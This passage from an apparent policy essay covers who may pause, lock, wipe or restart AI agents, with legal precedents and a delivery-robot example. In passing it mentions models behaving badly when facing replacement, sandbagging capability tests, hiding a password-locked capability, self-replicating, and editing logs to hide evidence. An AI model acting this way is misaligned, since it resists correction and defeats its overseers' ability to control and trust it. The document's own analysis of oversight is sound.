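Instructions like these can also fail if someone deceives the model. Ash, for example, deleted its own memory files for a stranger who had copied its owner's name. The shop is safer giving its agent an account that cannot delete the backups, because then nobody can talk the agent into deleting them.

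### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Retiring a model therefore disables it without wiping it, since customers lose access but the company can bring the model back.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement. The company also thought that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

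Anthropic's promise is weaker than a legal duty. It would not protect the memory of a customer's agent, such as the delivery robot's maps. Anthropic also allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement, so a deletion order like the one Everalbum received could override the promise.

### Could a system have an interest in not being wiped?

Anderson argues that Andrew meets most, if not all, of the requirements philosophers have proposed for moral standing, and that forcing him to follow the Three Laws is therefore immoral. She also objects to imposing the laws on less sophisticated machines. She borrows from Kant's argument about cruelty to animals, worrying that people who get used to mistreating humanlike machines may treat other people worse.

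Nobody knows whether any current AI system has interests. If one does, stopping it might resemble putting a person under anaesthetic, while wiping the only copy might resemble killing them. People who later learn that a system had interests can restart it if they only stopped it, but not if they wiped its only copy.

Sceptics can reply that a model trained on human writing will probably produce text about wanting to survive whether or not it wants anything, so such text is poor evidence that it does. It is also unclear what would die. If someone wipes one delivery robot in a fleet of 1,000, the same model still runs on the provider's servers and steers the other 999. And a company could use its model's supposed interests as an excuse to keep a dangerous system running.

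Saving a copy resolves much of this disagreement. A large model's weights might fill a few terabytes, which cost less than $100 a month to store. Even a small chance that the model has interests could justify that expense. That chance is not a reason to leave a dangerous system running, because the system could be restarted later from the saved weights.

Keeping a copy costs much more if the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, because someone has to guard it against theft. If a model could help people make biological weapons and nobody could store it securely, the danger to human lives would outweigh a speculative interest in its survival.

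### Who should be able to do what to the delivery robot

The table shows how the asymmetry applies to the shop's robot. Locking the robot and cutting its service have separate columns because only locking acts on the shop's own machine.

| Who | Pause the robot | Lock it | Cut its service | Wipe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Yes, with one press and no login | No | No | No |
| Person it threatens | Yes | Only with proportionate force, if a pause is not enough | No, but she may block it from her own systems | No |
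| The shop | Yes | Yes | Yes, by closing its account | Its own data, if two people approve and after a delay |
| Provider or maker | Yes, if it has evidence of danger | Only for serious danger, and it must tell the shop at once | Yes, on published grounds, with notice unless the danger is immediate | Its own model, after giving notice, but not the shop's data |
| Public authority | Yes, through an officer on the spot | By a short-lived order | By a short-lived order | Only with a court's approval, after saving the evidence |

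The intruder has no row because he has no authority to do any of these things.

Everyone listed in the table can pause the robot, but nobody can wipe all of it alone. The shop cannot delete the provider's model, and the provider cannot delete the shop's maps. A person who has to smash the robot to free herself may unavoidably destroy some data, but that gives her no right to erase its memory afterwards.

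Two-person approval was a poor rule for the stop button because a missed stop could injure a child. It works much better for a wipe because the robot has already stopped. Suppose two managers each independently approve 5% of the wipe requests they should refuse. Requiring both to agree reduces wrongful wipes from 5% of such requests to 0.25%. If each also refuses 5% of proper requests, the share of proper requests refused rises from 5% to nearly 10%, but the shop can ask again the next day.

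The robot's software could announce a planned wipe to everyone at the shop and wait seven days before carrying it out. During that time, an objection from any one of them would be enough to cancel the wipe, just as one press is enough to stop the robot. The delay would protect the shop if an intruder had stolen both managers' passwords.

Recoverable deletion helps when nobody notices a wipe in time to stop it. The shop's cloud firm could move deleted files for 30 days to separate storage that the robot's own account can't access. If someone tricked the robot's agent into deleting its maps, the shop could restore them after a day's disruption.

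### When a pause is the dangerous choice

The table assumes that the robot can halt safely where it is. If it is crossing a tram line, a pause could endanger passengers, while deleting last month's camera footage would hurt nobody. The authority required should therefore depend on the worst lasting harm a command could do in the circumstances.

Pausing an agent that dispatches ambulances might require as much authority as wiping it, because restarting the agent will not bring back someone who died waiting. Anyone could raise the alarm, but a trained supervisor should carry out the pause, as at a Californian refinery. If staff can take over within seconds, a pause is much safer, and more people could reasonably be allowed to order one.

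### When only deletion ends the danger

Suppose thieves steal the provider's model and use it to run hacking agents on a rented server. The cloud firm can disable the server without wiping it, and the data on it may help the police find the thieves' other copies of the model.

If the agents copy themselves onto thousands of private computers, deletion may be the only effective response. The police cannot lock all those computers without cutting off their owners, and any agent they miss might start the spread again. The PlugX operation is a good model. Its warrant covered only one program and had an expiry date, the command was tested beforehand, and the owners were notified.

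Getting nine warrants took months, but agents might spread in hours. A government that expects such an emergency should decide in advance who may order a deletion and under what conditions, and should test the command, as a rocket range does. A judge could approve these rules beforehand and review each deletion afterwards. But officials may not know how many copies of an agent exist, whereas a range has a single rocket to track, so they should be less confident that destroying the copies they can find will end the danger.

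Stopping a robot also does not help someone whose privacy it has already invaded. If the delivery robot has filmed a woman through her bedroom window, she has good reason to want the recording deleted even if the robot is switched off. She should have a legal right to make the shop delete it, as European data protection law already provides in many circumstances. That right would not entitle her to wipe the robot. The shop should also keep the recording out of its 30-day store, unless she or the police need it as evidence.

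## Who answers for a wrongful stop, and who may restart the system?

A broad right to stop machines is easier to accept if people who misuse it are held accountable. The law could fine them, make them pay for the harm or excuse honest mistakes. It could also hold people liable for leaving a dangerous machine running. These rules would affect whether people stop a machine in the first place, because someone who expects a fine may decide not to.

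### Fines for needless stops

British railways have long threatened to penalise passengers who pull the alarm for no reason. Perez quotes a 1933 rule book in which the handle carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. According to Perez, TfL's *Byelaws* now forbid passengers on the London Underground, the Docklands Light Railway and the London Overground to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". The Strategic Rail Authority's *Railway Byelaws* (2005) use the same words for other British trains and set a maximum fine of level 3 on the standard scale, currently £1,000. Staff who reasonably suspect a breach may demand the person's name and address.

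A passenger who smells smoke has reasonable cause to pull the alarm even if nothing is on fire. A separate, stricter rule lets passengers stop an escalator only "in an emergency". Read literally, that would not cover a rider who mistakes a trapped scarf for a trapped child. The "reasonable cause" standard would suit AI systems better, since strangers will often misread what a robot is about to do.

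Even a small risk of an unfair fine can discourage people from stopping a machine when they should. Suppose a city fines people $1,000 for stopping a delivery robot needlessly, and an honest mistake has a 1% chance of leading to a fine. A needless stop then costs the pedestrian $10 on average, and the late parcel costs someone else $5. If she cares about other people's losses as much as her own, she will stop the robot only when the chance of a $50,000 injury is above 15 / 50,015, or about 1 in 3,300. Without the fine, the threshold would be about 1 in 10,000. If she gives strangers' losses only a tenth of that weight, the fine raises her threshold to about 1 in 480.

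A prankster also tends to run away, while someone who presses the button to save a child usually stays to help, so staff are more likely to get the helper's name. The city could reduce this problem by fining only people who knew there was no danger.

### Why an open button can protect the shop

In 1994 Eugene Holzhauer was riding an escalator in a Saks Fifth Avenue shop in Maryland when it suddenly stopped. He stumbled down ten to twelve steps and injured his shoulder. An employee restarted the escalator with a key and it ran normally, but nobody knew why it had stopped.

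Holzhauer sued the shop and the company that maintained the escalator. He had no evidence of a particular fault, so he would have had to rely on *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. It applies only if such accidents ordinarily happen because someone was careless and the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury.

In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co* (Chasanow, 1997), Maryland's highest court ruled that a man hurt when an escalator stopped suddenly could not use res ipsa loquitur, the doctrine that lets jurors infer negligence from the accident itself. The escalator had an emergency stop button at each end, within reach of hundreds of customers every day. The shop therefore did not have exclusive control, and someone pressing a button was at least as likely to have caused the stop as a fault was. The court added that escalators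 are too complex for jurors to judge without an expert. In *Tinder v. Nordstrom, Inc* (1997), the Washington Court of Appeals also ruled against a shopper hurt when an escalator stopped suddenly.

If somebody did press the button at Saks, that person had left, and just the possibility that someone had pressed it helped the shop. A delivery company could benefit in the same way if its robot braked sharply and a cyclist ran into it.

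A timestamped log of the button's use would have shown whether anyone had pressed it, but not who. Even with that log, Holzhauer might still have lost. In *Barbara Jones v. Schindler Elevator Corp., et al* (Leahy, 2018), a woman injured on an escalator at Macy's claimed that video showed nobody pressing the button. Maintenance records showed that the escalator had repeatedly shut down about six months earlier, when someone found chewing gum in the handrail inlet, and had reportedly shut down again two weeks before her accident. She still lost, because she had no expert to explain why the escalator stopped.

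A robot's log should record whether a button, a remote command, a lost signal or an internal fault caused each stop, and its owner should have to show the log to anyone the stop injures. If the owner kept no log, a court could presume that an internal fault caused the stop. This would encourage owners to keep records without making bystanders who press the button identify themselves.

Remote stops are easier to trace than button presses, because a properly signed command shows whose key signed it. Liability can therefore restrain the firms and officials who send such commands more than it can restrain people who press a button. This is fortunate, because those firms and officials are the ones who can stop a whole fleet.

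### Honest mistakes, compensation and failing to stop

A bystander who honestly believes that a robot is dangerous should probably owe nothing for stopping it, because she has seconds to decide and a mistake does little harm. A provider has engineers and error logs, so it should need reasonable grounds as well as an honest belief. An official who acts in good faith could be protected from personal liability while the government remained liable. Few officials would sign an order if doing so put their own savings at risk.

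Whoever gains from a needless stop could be liable for the losses it causes. If a marketplace excludes a shop's robot and then delivers the shop's orders with its own robot, it could owe the shop the lost income. A bystander who stops a robot to protect a stranger's child usually gains nothing, so she wouldn't be liable. When a government stops a system to protect the public and the danger turns out not to exist, taxpayers could compensate the owner. That would give officials a reason to write narrower orders, but officials in a poor city might be afraid to act at all.

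Liability for failing to stop a system works well only alongside liability for stopping it needlessly. The agent that dispatches ambulances, for example, is worth stopping only when the chance of a fault is above 30%. A provider that had to pay only for missed faults would save money by stopping the agent at the slightest suspicion, while one that had to pay only for needless stops would save money by never stopping it. The provider has a financial reason to use the 30% threshold only if it pays the same share of both kinds of harm. Crootof's proposed duty on companies that interfere with devices would cover only some of the needless stops.

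| Rule | Effect on a bystander | Effect on a firm | Effect on an official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for misuse | Deter some pranksters, but also some helpers | Little, unless fines rise with the firm's income | Little, if the government pays |
| Protection for honest mistakes | Makes her more willing to press | Speeds it up, but may excuse stopping a rival on weak evidence | Makes signing an order less risky |
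| Compensation by whoever gains | Almost none | Makes stopping a rival less tempting | Encourages narrower orders, or none |
| Liability for failing to stop | May make her walk away to avoid blame | Makes it act sooner, perhaps too soon | Makes the official act sooner, perhaps too broadly |

The best approach is probably to protect bystanders broadly and to hold firms liable both for wrongful stops and for failing to stop a system when they should. Liability works less well for officials, because a government pays for its mistakes with taxpayers' money. Some laws instead give governments a duty to act. Perez notes that the EU's Seveso Directive, which covers sites that handle dangerous chemicals, requires governments to prohibit a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

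The organisation, rather than the employee at the screen, should be liable for failing to stop a system. According to Perez, the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang coined the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs blame for a system without really controlling it. A remote operator whose employer tells her to watch 40 robots at once would be in that position.

### How the 737 MAX returned to service

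In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the model on 11 March, the European regulator did so on 12 March, and the FAA, the last of the main regulators to act, did so on 13 March.

The FAA acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. Its order took effect immediately but let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Even an emergency order therefore has to account for how a system can stop safely.

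The problem with the Boeing 737 MAX involved flight-control software called MCAS and how it interacted with a sensor and the pilots. The FAA had grounded the whole fleet at once. When it lifted the ban in November 2020, after 20 months, each plane had to qualify separately to fly again by receiving the corrections the FAA set out. The return also involved new software and pilot training.

Perez points out that the order set no date for the planes' return and did not require the accident investigation to finish first. The FAA had taken the same approach to the Boeing 787 in 2013, after two battery incidents. Airlines could fly the 787 again once they had modified its battery system by an approved method. This approach is sensible because an investigation may continue for years after engineers have removed the danger. But an order with no end date gives the regulator little reason to hurry,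 and the FAA was also checking the repair of a plane whose original design it had approved.

### The drilling ban that came back

In 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month ban on deepwater drilling. Perez recounts that a federal court blocked the ban, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department withdrew it and issued a second one to the same effect.

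The court held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in legal fees. An appeals court reversed this in 2013 because the original injunction had blocked only the first ban, not the department's power to issue another. The companies had won in court but still could not get back to work. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although the ban may not have been the only cause.

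The evidence supported a broad stop much better for the 737 MAX than for the rigs. Every MAX had the same flight-control software, so two crashes were evidence about the whole fleet. A blowout on one rig was much weaker evidence about another with different equipment and crew. Similarly, if one model steers 1,000 delivery robots, a fault in a few of them may justify stopping them all, but not robots that run on a competitor's model.

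The six-month drilling ban at least had an end date, but its length was a guess about how long the danger would last. A company that proved its rig safe after one month would still have had to wait. A better order would let a company resume as soon as it met stated conditions, and would expire unless officials showed that the danger remained.

Scholars disagree about whether to prevent cases like this by changing agencies' procedures or how courts review them. One useful rule would allow an agency to replace an order a court has blocked only if the new order is narrower or rests on new evidence.

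### Why restarting should be harder than stopping

Any customer at Saks could stop the escalator, but only someone with a key could restart it. Factory machines have a similar safeguard. Releasing an emergency stop button allows a restart but doesn't trigger one, because the person releasing it may not be able to see the whole machine. If releasing the button also started a conveyor, the belt could crush a colleague who was still freeing a worker's sleeve further along.

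TfL's *Escalators and moving walkways*, part of the London Underground rule book, describes how a station supervisor restarts an escalator:

1. Put a member of staff at each end, if available, and warn anyone who might be in the machine chamber.
2. Place barriers across both ends.
3. Check that the escalator is clear, then restart it.
4. Watch it for at least one full revolution and remove the barriers.

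If someone has isolated an escalator from its power supply, nobody may move it without permission from the person responsible for the isolation. This protects engineers working inside. A technician repairing a delivery robot should likewise be able to lock it until she has finished. A pedestrian who pressed the robot's stop button does not need a veto over the restart, since she may have left.

Before a software agent is restarted, somebody should also review or cancel its unfinished tasks. Perez points out that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. If the shop restarts its billing agent after a week, the agent might demand payment from customers who have paid in the meantime.

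### Who should certify the repair

The more serious the reason for the stop, the more independent the person who approves the restart should be. After a prank, the robot's remote operator can look through its cameras and restart it. If a wheel has jammed, a technician should inspect the robot first. If a faulty model has sent robots into traffic, the provider should repair the model, but someone who does not earn money from the robots should test the repair. If a government authority ordered the stop, that authority should decide whether to allow a restart, using conditions it has already published.

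A repair to an AI model is harder to certify than a repair to a battery. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately failed tests of dangerous capabilities, and one in which researchers trained a model to hide a capability until it received a password. A repaired model might therefore pass its test and still misbehave on the street. A gradual return offers some protection, as with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The shop could restart one robot on a quiet street, with an employee walking beside it.

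Connecticut plans to try out independent checks of AI models from 2027 to 2030. It may approve up to five organisations to verify whether models meet standards for reducing risk. But participation is voluntary, and the state cannot use the results in its own civil or administrative enforcement, so the scheme is a poor basis for deciding when a model may be restarted after an official stop order.

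Whoever certifies a repair needs records from before, during and after the stop:

- what triggered the stop, and who ordered it if it was a remote command
- the version of the model, its recent inputs and outputs, and any unfinished tasks
- what the engineers changed, how they tested it and who approved the restart

Perez recommends keeping essential records where the agent cannot reach them, because an agent that can edit its own logs could remove evidence. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require a provider to store the relevant records when it limits or stops a service over a major security threat. The records should be kept at least until the deadline for challenging the stop has passed.

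### Perez's proposal for emergency orders

Perez wants legislators to let the responsible agency order cloud firms, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools to interrupt an agent when this is necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to:

- identify the activity to stop and limit disruption to other users
- give reasons
- expire after a short period fixed by law, unless the agency shows afresh that it is still necessary
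- set conditions for resuming, and name who may certify that the company has met them

Anyone affected could get a prompt review. This combines the best features of the two American cases. As with the 737 MAX, a company would know what it had to repair, and the agency would have to keep justifying the order. The US Clean Air Act is a precedent for a short limit. It lets the environmental regulator issue emergency orders lasting up to 60 days when going to court first is not practicable.

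A weakness of the expiry rule is that a dangerous agent could start again if officials miss the deadline for renewing the order. Legislators could reduce this risk by stating that an expired order does not certify the agent as safe. Its provider would still be liable for restarting it without a proper repair.

Giving reasons for an order and reviewing it may also be difficult when the evidence is secret. Publishing how someone got round a model's safeguards could help other attackers. A judge could examine those details in private while the agency published a summary. The court should be able to narrow an order as well as cancel it, since it may agree that one agent is dangerous but not that the cloud firm should cut off its other customers. Perez's proposal also does not settle who would compensate those customers.

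Perez found no current AI law that specifies who may authorise a system's return to service, or on what evidence. The EU's AI Act does not explain how a deployer that has suspended a risky system should decide when to use it again. Korea has an emergency shutdown power but no dedicated institution to support it. Vietnam's authorities can require a company to have its system reassessed, which is closer to a test for restarting it.

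The proposed AI Kill Switch Act provides for review and for preserving records, but it sets no time limit or conditions for resumption. A company could therefore repair its model and still not know what it had to prove, or to whom, before switching it back on.
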